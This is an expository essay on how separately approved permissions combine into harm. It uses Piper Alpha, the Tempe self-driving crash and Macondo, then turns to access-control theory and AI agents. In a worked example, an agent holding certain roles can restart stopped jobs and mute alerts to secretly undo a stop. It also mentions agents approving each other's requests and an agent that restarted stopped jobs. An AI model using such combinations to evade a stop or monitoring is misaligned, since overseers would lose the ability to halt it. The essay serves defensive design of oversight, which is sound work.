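On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, about 110 miles from Aberdeen, killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the government published his report on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises his findings.

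The platform had two pumps for condensate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. Pump B was running and pump A was the spare. Before maintaining any equipment, workers needed a permit to work, a written authorisation for a particular job. Vielvoye (1990), who reported on the inquiry for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, explains that permits came from a central point to ensure that a job didn't conflict with other work in progress.

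Pump A had two permits that day, one for an overhaul of the pump and one for testing its relief valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high. Workers took the valve to a workshop and covered the hole in the pipe with a metal plate called a blind flange. This was safe as long as pump A stayed off.

The valve wasn't ready by the end of the shift, so the crew put off the rest of the job until the next day instead of working overtime. Their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operating staff. At the shift handover, the outgoing staff mentioned the work on the pump but not the missing valve. The two permits didn't refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

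At about 9.45 p.m. pump B stopped and wouldn't restart. The control-room staff knew only about the overhaul permit for pump A. Engineers Ireland considers it reasonable that they thought of using pump A, since its overhaul hadn't started and its fault wasn't especially serious. When they tried to start it, condensate leaked out around the metal plate and exploded.

The shutdown channel failed at the last of its five links, staying stopped. Pump A had to stay off for two reasons, and the paperwork let someone cancel one without seeing the other. Cullen recommended that every permit system include a procedure for locking and tagging the valves that isolate equipment. If each job has its own lock on the same valve, removing one lock leaves the other in place, even if the person removing it doesn't know about the second job.

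The platform's earlier practice had made the conflict less likely. Rae, who worked on Piper Alpha, told a US National Academies workshop that the platform usually shut down for three to six weeks in summer while workers tested the relief valves. During a shutdown, nobody had a reason to start a spare pump in a hurry. In 1988 the platform kept producing, which Rae attributed to demand for oil and the money it brought in. This is one worker's recollection, but it suggests that a permit system that was adequate during a shutdown became dangerous once production continued.

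The two permits fit the wider definition of a feature interaction, which includes requirements for the whole system, in this case that nobody starts a pump whose relief valve is missing. Staff could have cancelled the overhaul and started the pump safely if the overhaul had been the only job. If the valve test had been the only job, staff looking up pump A would have found no overhaul permit to cancel, and would have had more reason to ask why the pump was off. With both jobs open, cancelling the overhaul seemed to be enough to make the pump safe to start.

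However, the permit system didn't work properly even for single jobs. The Center for Chemical Process Safety lists permits that lacked signatures or gas-test results, and supervisors who left permits on a desk when the procedure required them to hand each one to the responsible person. If the supervisor had followed that rule, the operating staff would probably have learned about the valve. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), the plate also leaked, although workers were supposed to fix such plates securely.

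A death nine months earlier had exposed both weaknesses. Cullen recalled in a 2018 speech that a night shift had improvised during a lifting job without getting an additional permit, and that the day shift hadn't passed on enough information. The company's investigation didn't examine the quality of the handover. Managers assumed the permit system was working because nobody reported problems with it. In June 1988, government inspectors visited the platform and missed several obvious deficiencies. By then, Cullen said, people were operating the permit system "in a casual and unsafe manner".

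Cullen had to infer how the leak began, because key witnesses had died and, as The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* notes, most of the physical evidence had sunk to the bottom of the sea. Vielvoye reports that several explanations of the first leak remained possible. The Herald later covered a civil case in which Occidental's successor as the platform's operator sought to recover £140 million it had paid in damages. The judge, Lord Caplan, blamed workers for the disaster, without having seen Cullen's report. That needn't contradict Cullen, because workers can make mistakes in a system that makes those mistakes likely. Even so, the two permits are only the most probable explanation of the first explosion.

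### The fire pumps and the neighbouring platforms

Although a fire pump has to start when needed and an off-switch has to stop something, both depend on a similar chain of links. Piper Alpha's diesel fire pumps could start automatically, but staff switched them to manual while divers were in the water around the platform. This protected the divers, presumably because a pump that starts unexpectedly can pull a diver towards its intake.

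With the pumps on manual, someone had to reach them to start them, and after the explosion nobody could. Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* reports that damage to the control room also prevented anyone from starting them there, so the pumps got no signal to start. Manual starting was an acceptable substitute for automatic starting if a small fire broke out in another part of the platform, but an explosion could both start a fire and cut people off from the pumps.

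The pump setting comes closer to a true interaction than the two permits do. Automatic mode met the requirement for fighting fires and manual mode met the one for protecting divers, but neither met both if a fire broke out during a dive. The conflict wasn't hidden, because anyone who set the pumps to manual knew they would no longer start by themselves. In 1983 an audit had recommended ending the practice, which company policy didn't require. A narrower rule, such as using manual mode only while a diver was close to an intake, might have served both purposes.

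Automatic pumps probably would not have saved the platform. Corrosion had damaged the pipes that distributed the water, and tests in May 1988 found that about half the sprinkler heads in the module where the fires were most severe were blocked. Managers had known about blocked heads since 1984, and the project to replace the pipes was behind schedule. This maintenance failure had nothing to do with divers. The inquiry therefore shows that the manual setting disabled the pumps, but not how many people died as a result.

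Meanwhile, oil and gas kept reaching the fire. Piper Alpha was the hub of a network of platforms joined by pipelines, and different companies owned or operated the platforms. Managers on the other platforms knew something was wrong, but not how bad it was. They assumed they would be told to shut down if necessary. The explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, so no instruction came, and the other platforms took 30 to 60 minutes to shut off their flow.

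The managers' assumption was reasonable for most emergencies, since shutting down a platform is expensive and the people at the scene usually know the most. It fails when the emergency destroys the means of giving the order. Both the signal and the decision failed because each manager had left the decision to someone who could no longer communicate. The same thing happened aboard Piper Alpha, where 81 people died from smoke in the living quarters while waiting for instructions.

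The stop took half an hour, which was also far too long by one estimate from inside the company. Earlier in 1988, an engineering manager there had warned that a fire fed by a large store of hydrocarbons could destroy the structure within 10 to 15 minutes. Even an immediate stop wouldn't have emptied the gas pipelines. Cullen cites a 1986 consultants' report that estimated depressurising them would take hours, while the Center for Chemical Process Safety's summary gives several days.

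Cullen's remedy was to require each operator to have a procedure for shutting down during an emergency on a connected platform. Almost immediately after the disaster, the government also ordered operators to install emergency shutdown valves close to the waterline or move existing ones there. It is less clear that this case began with separate approvals. The companies evidently connected their platforms without agreeing on what a manager should do after losing contact with another platform, but the published summaries don't show who, if anyone, reviewed that question.

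### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that a division of Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes three earlier decisions that left the operator as the main protection.

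The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. The engineers recognised this feature interaction in advance and avoided it by disabling one of the features, which removed a protection.

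Uber also restricted its system's braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking very abruptly, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the danger was real, and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The software then braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though braking hard could have made the collision less severe.

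The third decision was to reduce the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Previously, one operator had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made recording simpler, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. But the operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague in the car who might notice a danger or a distracted driver.

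The car's data show how these decisions worked together in the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
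| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back from braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The one-second delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. The software had detected her early enough, but it discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it changed its classification, so it couldn't predict her path. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although operators encountered them routinely. The first link, noticing the problem, failed because of these shortcomings in Uber's system alone.

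The next two links depended mostly on the operator. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. It also cited research showing that people are very bad at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and tend to get worse as the system becomes more reliable.

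Each time Uber decided to remove a protection, it relied on the operator to make up for the loss, though it had reason to doubt that operators were always attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators using phones against its rules and dismissed nine of them. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos.

A rough calculation suggests that ending the one-second delay without relaxing the limits on braking would have helped only a little. The software could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have slowed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, and hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39.

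Volvo's braking might have made a much bigger difference. In Volvo's simulations, it started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, it reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph. The car didn't always need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. But Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its pedestrian braking was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

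The conflict between Volvo's braking and Uber's system was a true interaction, but the crash as a whole was not, because Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian and the operator wasn't watching the road. The case is relevant to separately granted permissions because the effect of removing one protection depended on which others remained, a point the NTSB makes about Volvo's braking. Switching off that braking would have mattered less with two attentive operators, and relying on one operator would have mattered less if the car could still brake by itself.

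These decisions were probably not separate approvals that each passed a check. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. Investigators established the reasons for each decision, but not that anyone reviewed it carefully. A lack of review is a simpler explanation than several sound reviews that missed how the decisions would combine.

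When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had reversed most of these decisions. Within nine months, it had resolved the technical conflict that had seemed to require switching off Volvo's braking. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should prevail, so that Volvo's protection could stay on. It also ended the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to lessen an unavoidable collision, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20. Two people again rode in each car, and a camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

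### Two checks at the Macondo well

In 2010, a crew on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was closing off the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Cullen describes two checks that should have shown whether the well was sealed. Engineers had plugged it with cement and believed the job had gone well because the fluid they expected back had returned to the rig. This didn't rule out every way the plug could fail, but they skipped an evaluation of the cement because a later pressure test would show whether the seal held.

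For that test, the drillers reduced the pressure inside the well and watched to see whether it stayed down. After the third attempt, it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a clear sign that the well was leaking. According to the chief counsel to the national commission that investigated the disaster, the drillers appear to have assumed from the start that the cement was sound. They repeated the test and proposed explanations until they had convinced themselves that it was. Work then went ahead, and the well blew out.

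It seemed acceptable to skip the evaluation because a test would follow. When the test result was bad, it seemed explainable because the cement job had apparently succeeded. Each check would have been more useful if the people responsible for it had acted as though the other didn't exist. The first link partly worked, since the gauge showed the problem, but the drillers didn't accept that there was a problem, so nobody decided to stop.

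Much of this was plain error. The drillers should have acted on the pressure reading, which meant the same thing whether or not anyone had evaluated the cement. Cullen's account also doesn't show that they knew the evaluation had been skipped. If they didn't, a simple remedy would be for anyone who skips a check to tell the people running the remaining check that it is now the only one.

### Hindsight and selection

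All three accidents are well documented because they ended in disaster. If the spare pump hadn't been needed that day, no public inquiry would have examined the two permits that didn't refer to each other. These cases show that separate approvals can combine to disable a protection, and how, but not how often this happens or how often it leads to harm. Estimating those rates would require counting all comparable combinations, including the harmless ones.

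According to the Tempe investigation, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. That total includes trips with two operators and trips with earlier versions of the software, so it doesn't show how often the cars ran with all three protections weakened. Even if every trip had been the same, one death would be too few to estimate a rate from.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Piper Alpha's managers had received several reports that predicted the disaster fairly accurately, and Cullen was right to criticise them for not assessing the danger systematically. But to judge how obvious those reports were, we would also need to know how many other alarming reports the managers had read that came to nothing. At Uber, records from September 2016 until shortly before the Tempe crash list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. A manager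 could easily have found it reassuring that another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them and that the test car hit something in only two.

Other famous accidents fit the pattern less well. Cullen's speech also covers the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. Captains had asked for indicator lights to show whether the doors were closed, and head office had refused. The refusal broke the first link, but it was a single decision that managers could have recognised as bad from the request alone. Most of the eight accidents in the speech similarly involve neglected warnings or poor maintenance. Cullen chose them to illustrate ignored warnings, so they don't show that combinations are rare.

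Griffeth's count of telephone features avoided this problem by examining every pair on a list of features, whether or not the pair had ever caused trouble. An equivalent study of an oil platform would check every pair of permits open on an ordinary day and record which pairs affected the same equipment.

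## Rights that are harmless apart and harmful together

Checking every pair of permits on an oil platform would mean gathering paperwork from several offices. A computer system already records who may do what, so a program can check all the permissions at once. Researchers in access control, the branch of computer security that deals with permissions, have worked out what such a check can find and how hard it is to do.

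### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table with a row for each subject, such as a person or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, give an example with two running programs, Sam and Joe. Sam creates two files, then lets Joe execute one and read the other:

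| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Commands change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of steps, such as adding a right or creating a new subject. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

The "safety question" is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't contain it before. Harrison and colleagues wanted someone about to give away a right to be able to tell whether it could then spread to people who shouldn't have it. To get a useful answer, that person first removes from the table anyone they trust not to pass the right on.

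Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. They showed how to make an access matrix imitate any such machine:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
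2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
3. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine needs more tape, the command also creates a subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every machine, so no algorithm can answer the safety question for every matrix.

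The theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm that always works for systems in which each command performs a single step. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof for this class. But such systems are too simple to be of much use. For example, they can't create a file and record its owner in one command.

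Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports a later result about systems that never remove anything. For these systems, the safety question is decidable if each command tests for only one right, but undecidable in general if commands can test for two. An analyst can follow the rights one at a time when each command depends on one right, but not when a command needs two rights that may have arrived by different routes.

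The model also shows why the right to do something differs from the right to decide who may do it. The second right is easy to give away by accident. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) studies how answers to a coding agent's permission prompts can change the policy that governs the agent, so someone who thinks they are approving one action may be changing the rules for later ones.

### A simpler language for permissions

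Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that the basic operations of protection systems look simple but "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways". The take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, also studied, makes the problem manageable by fixing the commands in advance. It has four:

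- **Take:** if x has the "take" right over y, x can copy any of y's rights for itself.
- **Grant:** if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any of its own rights.
- **Create:** x can create something new and have rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights that it has.

Suppose an agent has the take right over a backup program, and the backup program has the take right over an administrator's account that can delete logs. The agent can copy the backup program's take right and use it to copy the right to delete logs. Whoever gave the agent its right over the backup program may never have checked what rights the backup program had.

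A computer can find such chains by treating the system as a network, with a link wherever one party has a take or grant right over another. If every party in a chain is active and willing to cooperate, a right can pass along it in either direction. Chains that include passive objects, such as files, must meet some extra conditions. The time the check takes grows only in proportion to the size of the network, even though the parties can create any number of new objects.

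However, the model can't express some useful rules. For example, an administrator can't let an agent take one of an account's rights without letting it take all the others. Anyone who designs a permission system faces the same tradeoff. If permissions can depend on arbitrary conditions, administrators can write almost any rule they want, but no tool can check every possible set of rules. A more limited language excludes some of those rules but can make a complete check possible.

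Even a complete check of this kind would have missed the problem with the agent that restarted stopped jobs, because the agent used a right that an administrator had deliberately given it rather than acquiring a new one. To find harmful combinations, a reviewer also needs to consider all the rights a party already holds.

### Separation of duty

Separation of duty is the rule that no single party may hold all the rights needed to complete a sensitive action. It began in accounting, according to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026). In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri illustrate it with a four-step purchase: ordering the goods, checking the invoice against the order, checking that the goods have arrived, and authorising payment. A company might require at least three people for the whole purchase and forbid anyone from both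 ordering the goods and authorising payment.

Static separation limits which rights each person holds, so nobody has the full set. Dynamic separation may let an employee perform any step, but it keeps a history of each purchase and stops the employee from performing a second step on the same one. Static separation is simpler because it needs no history, but it can fail when rights change. Suppose Bob orders some goods, then loses the right to order and gains the right to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both rights at once. Li and colleagues suggest clearing open purchases before such a change, or keeping a history for them.

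Large organisations usually assign rights to roles, such as "buyer", and then assign people to the roles. To separate duties, they declare pairs of roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. Li and colleagues point out that people often confuse this mechanism with the policy it is meant to enforce. If the buyer role already includes the right to authorise payment, a buyer can both order goods and authorise payment for them, even if excluded from other roles.

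Some exclusions are weaker still, and only stop a user from activating two roles at the same time. Documentation from the database company Sybase gives the example of senior auditor and equipment buyer. Li and colleagues note that this kind of rule doesn't enforce separation of duty, because a user who holds both roles can buy equipment in one session and audit the purchase in the next.

They also worked out how hard each part of the arrangement is to check. Let k be the smallest number of people who, under the policy, can hold all the listed rights between them.

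| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do fewer than k people hold all the listed rights between them? | Hard in general, but easy if k is small |
| Does everyone's set of roles obey the exclusion rules? | Easy |
| Do the exclusion rules guarantee the policy, however people are assigned to roles? | Hard, even if each rule excludes one pair of roles and k is 2 |

"Hard" here means coNP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves coNP-complete problems quickly in every case. The easy check on exclusion rules is therefore of little use unless someone has also determined whether the rules are adequate, which is the hard problem. When k is 2, it is simpler to skip the rules, add up each person's rights and compare the total with the policy.

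Exclusion rules still have advantages. Administrators need to repeat the hard check only when the contents or hierarchy of the roles change, which is less often than people change roles. There are also fewer roles than people. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Programs that solve logic problems of this type often work well in practice. Li and colleagues also show how to generate adequate rules directly from a policy.

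### Three roles and four rights

Suppose a company wants to make sure that nobody can secretly undo a stop. Doing so takes two rights, one to restart a stopped job and one to mute the alert that a restart sets off. The company's policy is that no single person or agent may hold both. It has three roles:

| Role | Restart jobs | Mute alerts | Edit the schedule | Read logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Yes | | | Yes |
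| Maintenance | | Yes | | Yes |
| Planning | | | Yes | Yes |

Each role is safe by itself. Of the three possible pairs, only Recovery and Maintenance together include both rights, so the company enforces the policy by declaring those two roles mutually exclusive.

Later, an administrator gives the Planning role the right to mute alerts, so that planned outages don't wake anyone. Planning on its own still passes the company's check because it doesn't include the right to restart jobs, and everyone still obeys the exclusion rule. But an agent that already holds Recovery and Planning can now secretly undo a stop, even though it holds the same roles as before.

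The permissions in the original table also violate Li and colleagues' assumption that holding one permission never implies holding another. Someone who can edit the schedule can effectively restart a stopped job by setting it to run in five minutes. Maintenance and Planning were therefore an unsafe pair from the start, and Planning became unsafe by itself once it included the right to mute alerts. The check missed both problems because the policy listed the right to restart a job instead of every right that could make the job run again.

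*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in coding agents, which write and run software. For each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, the paper identified the smallest groups of people and AI models that could cause it. One agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts its file editor but leaves it access to the command line, which can also change files. Acting alone, it could cause the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in its normal building mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode does remove the command line, and the number of outcomes it could cause alone fell from 552 in the default mode to 76 in planning mode.

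The settings of a third agent, Codex, showed why it matters how many parties an action needs. Switching from "ask for approval" to "full access" added only two outcomes to the 597 already possible, but it removed the need for a second party's approval from the 279 that had required it. These figures describe what each configuration allows, not how often agents bring about those outcomes.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily separate duties. Chen and colleagues found that new agents often held the same authority as the original, which gave the system another way to take an action but didn't require the agents to act together. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* warns that if agents can approve one another's requests, separation turns into self-approval. Limits on individual agents can fail too. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that two agents allowed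 one purchase each can make two for the same task. One relevant safeguard appears in the agent system described in *L3M* (2026), where an agent can give permissions to agents it creates but never to itself.

### Rights that meet across programs

Checking each party's rights separately can also miss a combination spread over two programs. Android gives each app its own permissions, but apps can send messages to one another. "Permission re-delegation" happens when an app with a permission performs a protected action for an app that the user never gave that permission.

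In 2011, Felt, Wang and colleagues examined 872 Android apps for *Permission Re-Delegation* and found that 320 of them (37%) held significant permissions and had parts that other apps could freely contact. These apps were at risk, but not necessarily flawed. The researchers then checked Android's 16 core apps for actual flaws and confirmed 15, spread over five apps. The Settings app, for instance, switched Wi-Fi or location tracking on and off in response to messages meant to come from its own buttons, without checking which app had sent them. Android's developers fixed several of the flaws, but Demissie, Ceccato and Shar later detected the same kind of vulnerability in 30 of 595 open-source apps.

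Felt and colleagues call re-delegation a special case of the "confused deputy" problem. *The Confused Deputy*, by Hardy, describes the problem with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The company also let the compiler write to its own folder so that it could record statistics, but that folder also held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrote it. Hardy argues that the code for writing the output had been correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

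A confused deputy has authority from two sources and uses the wrong one. The compiler should have written the customer's output with the customer's authority, which didn't cover the billing file. Re-delegation is narrower because it concerns permissions a user gives to an app. It can happen without a mix-up between two sources of authority, for example when a developer leaves an app's internal function open to other apps.

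Hardy's remedy is a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would hand the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would use that token for the output. Felt and colleagues didn't want to depend on every app's developer to use the right token. They proposed that when app R sends a message to app D, Android should reduce D's permissions to those that both apps have:

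P(D) becomes P(D) ∩ P(R).

This prevented all the attacks they had found, but it could also lead apps to ask for more permissions. For example, one app used a separate barcode scanner to identify a beer, then found bars that served it. Under the new rule, the app would have needed its own camera permission. Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user for temporary permission in such cases.

They also acknowledged that an app could get around the rule by saving a request and carrying it out later with its full permissions. They expected this to be rare among ordinary apps, but it could be much more common among AI agents, since an agent that keeps a to-do list routinely stores requests and acts on them later.

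### Logs, alerts, schedules and accounts

Li and colleagues start a separation policy by identifying a sensitive task. The standard examples involve money, such as the four-step purchase. Bishop writes mainly about secrecy and says many security policies aim to prevent the unauthorised release of information. An approver who equates sensitivity with money or secrecy can easily overlook rights that affect whether people can see what a system is doing and stop it.

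| Right | Why it may seem harmless | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old logs | It leaves less private data to steal | Noticing a problem that develops slowly |
| Mute alerts | It reveals no secrets and spends no money | Noticing a problem in time |
| Edit a schedule | It only runs jobs that people have already approved | Keeping a job stopped |
| Disable unused accounts | It leaves fewer accounts for an intruder to use | Sending the stop command |

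Deleting logs and disabling unused accounts can look like security improvements. But an account reserved for emergencies may go unused for months. If a program disables every account unused for 90 days, an engineer may discover during an emergency that the account with the right to stop the system no longer works.

Android's grading of permissions had a similar flaw. According to Felt and colleagues, "normal" permissions, which apps get automatically, included the right to vibrate the phone. An app that vibrates all night would only annoy most people, but an engineer on call might switch the phone off to sleep and then miss a real alert.

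In the three-role example, the policy included the right to mute alerts only because the company was already thinking about how someone might undo a stop. A policy written only to protect payments and customer data would have omitted restarting jobs and muting alerts, so it would have allowed every combination of the three roles.

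## When safe parts make a safe whole

An administrator who approves permissions one at a time relies on an argument: every permission is safe, so all of them together are safe. The conclusion follows if three statements are true:

1. When someone checked each permission, it led to no forbidden result by itself.
2. Each permission, by itself, still leads to the same results now that the others are in place.
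3. Anything that all the permissions lead to together, one of them leads to by itself.

The approver's check supports only the statement about single permissions at the time of the check. The other two are assumptions about the whole system, and they can fail even if every approver is careful and the list of forbidden results is complete.

### Rules with several premises

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models systems in which a result may need several permissions at once. The model is a network with a node for each permission and each result, and rules connect the nodes. A rule has one or more premises and a conclusion, and it fires only when all its premises are present. Mathematicians call such a network a directed hypergraph, because one connection can start from several nodes.

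The closure of a set of permissions A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden result.

The company with the Recovery, Maintenance and Planning roles could have used this method. Suppose it writes down three rules and forbids the conclusions of rules 2 and 3:

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
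| 1 | Edit the schedule | Restart jobs |
| 2 | Restart jobs, mute alerts | Secretly undo a stop |
| 3 | Delete logs, mute alerts | Hide a past fault |

An agent with the original Maintenance and Planning roles can read logs, mute alerts and edit the schedule. To compute the closure of these permissions, an algorithm gives each rule a counter for its missing premises and puts the permissions on a list. It takes items off the list one at a time and lowers the counter of every rule that has that item as a premise. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds the rule's conclusion to the list unless it has been there before. It stops when the list is empty.

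| Item taken off the list | Premises still missing from rules 1, 2 and 3 | New result |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1, 2, 2 | |
| Read logs | 1, 2, 2 | |
| Mute alerts | 1, 1, 1 | |
| Edit the schedule | 0, 1, 1 | Restart jobs |
| Restart jobs | 0, 0, 1 | Secretly undo a stop |
| Secretly undo a stop | 0, 0, 1 | |

The closure contains a forbidden result, so the two roles are unsafe together. The company's exclusion rule missed this pair. A reviewer can see why the pair is unsafe from the list of rules that fired, rule 1 and then rule 2, and can easily check it by hand.

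The method is fast. For n nodes and m rules with at most k premises each, it takes steps proportional to n + mk, written O(n + mk), because each node joins the list at most once and each counter goes down at most k times. With 1,000 nodes and 5,000 rules of up to four premises, that is on the order of 21,000 steps.

### Spera's counterexample

Spera's central theorem needs only three nodes. Let u₁ and u₂ be permissions and f a forbidden result, with one rule that leads from u₁ and u₂ together to f. Then

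cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Each permission is safe on its own, but the two together are unsafe, so the third statement in the administrator's argument is false for any system with such a rule.

Two safe sets of permissions, A and B, are safe together if every rule has exactly one premise. Each result then traces back through a chain of rules to a single starting permission, so cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and checking permissions one at a time is enough. The safety question in access control becomes harder for the same reason when commands can test for two rights instead of one.

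Spera concedes that this is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have long known it from rules of the form "if p and q, then r", and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine rights. Spera's companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), proves that the model is equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, a rule language for databases. Anyone using the model can therefore draw on the methods database researchers have already developed for updating such results after a small change without starting again.

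Better component design can sometimes fix the failure, although Spera writes that it can't. If the company changed its restart tool to refuse any job that a person had stopped, restarting jobs and muting alerts would no longer be enough to undo a stop, and rule 2 would disappear. The theorem does rule out relying on separate checks without knowing which joint rules exist, so the designer of the restart tool would have to know that jobs stopped by a person must stay stopped.

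### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is a set of permissions that lets an agent reach a forbidden result, while no smaller part of the set does. The agent's three permissions aren't minimal, because it can reach a forbidden result by muting alerts and editing the schedule, without reading logs. Those two permissions are minimal, since neither is enough alone. The other two minimal unsafe sets among the company's permissions are muting alerts with restarting jobs, and muting alerts with deleting logs. All three sets include muting alerts, so an agent without that permission can't reach either forbidden result.

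Every part of a safe set of permissions is also safe, so a group of agents that pool their permissions is unsafe exactly when the pool contains one of the minimal unsafe sets. Spera proposes computing the full list of these sets once and then checking each new group of agents against it.

A simple method that is always fast can test whether a given set is on the boundary. It computes the closure of the set, which must contain a forbidden result, and then computes the closure again with each member left out in turn, which must never produce one. A set of ten permissions needs eleven closures. According to Spera, this test is coNP-complete, like the hard checks on exclusion rules. If it were, this method would prove that P = NP, settling a famous open question in mathematics.

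The error seems to come from confusing two problems about transversals. A transversal is a selection that includes at least one member of each of several groups, and it is minimal if no member can be left out. In his proof, Spera cites earlier work by Eiter and Gottlob for the claim that recognising one minimal transversal is coNP-complete, but this can also be checked quickly, by leaving out one member at a time. It is not known how hard it is to check whether a list of minimal transversals is complete. Eiter and Gottlob say in *Hypergraph Transversal Computation and Related Problems in Logic and AI* that even this problem is "most likely not co-NP-complete", because a method only slightly slower than polynomial time exists.

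The main difficulty is that the boundary between safe and unsafe sets of permissions can be very long. Suppose secretly undoing a stop takes 20 steps, and either of two permissions is enough for each step. Any choice of one permission per step is a minimal unsafe set, so there are at least 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such sets.

In *Understanding the Complexity of Axiom Pinpointing in Lightweight Description Logics*, Peñaloza and Sertkaya (2017) show the same contrast in a closely related problem. They study minimal sets of rules, instead of permissions, that lead to a given conclusion. For rules like Spera's, testing whether a given set is minimal is easy, but deciding whether a particular rule belongs to any minimal set is NP-complete, another class of problems with no known fast method. Their earlier paper, *On the Complexity of Axiom Pinpointing in the EL Family*, reports that finding a minimal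 set below a given size is also NP-complete. A reviewer can therefore quickly check the permissions an agent holds today, but may be unable to list every dangerous combination in advance.

Two of Spera's other results also fail on small examples. The first is that adding permissions has diminishing returns, which Spera uses to guarantee the quality of a simple method for choosing permissions. But in the three-node example, u₁ and u₂ each add one node to the closure alone and three together. The second is that every safe new permission is the last missing premise of some rule. But if a rule needs three permissions and an agent holds one, adding a second may be safe without completing any rule. A reviewer who looked only for rules one premise short would miss a dangerous combination two approvals away. Neither error affects the closure method or the counterexample, which anyone can verify by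 hand.

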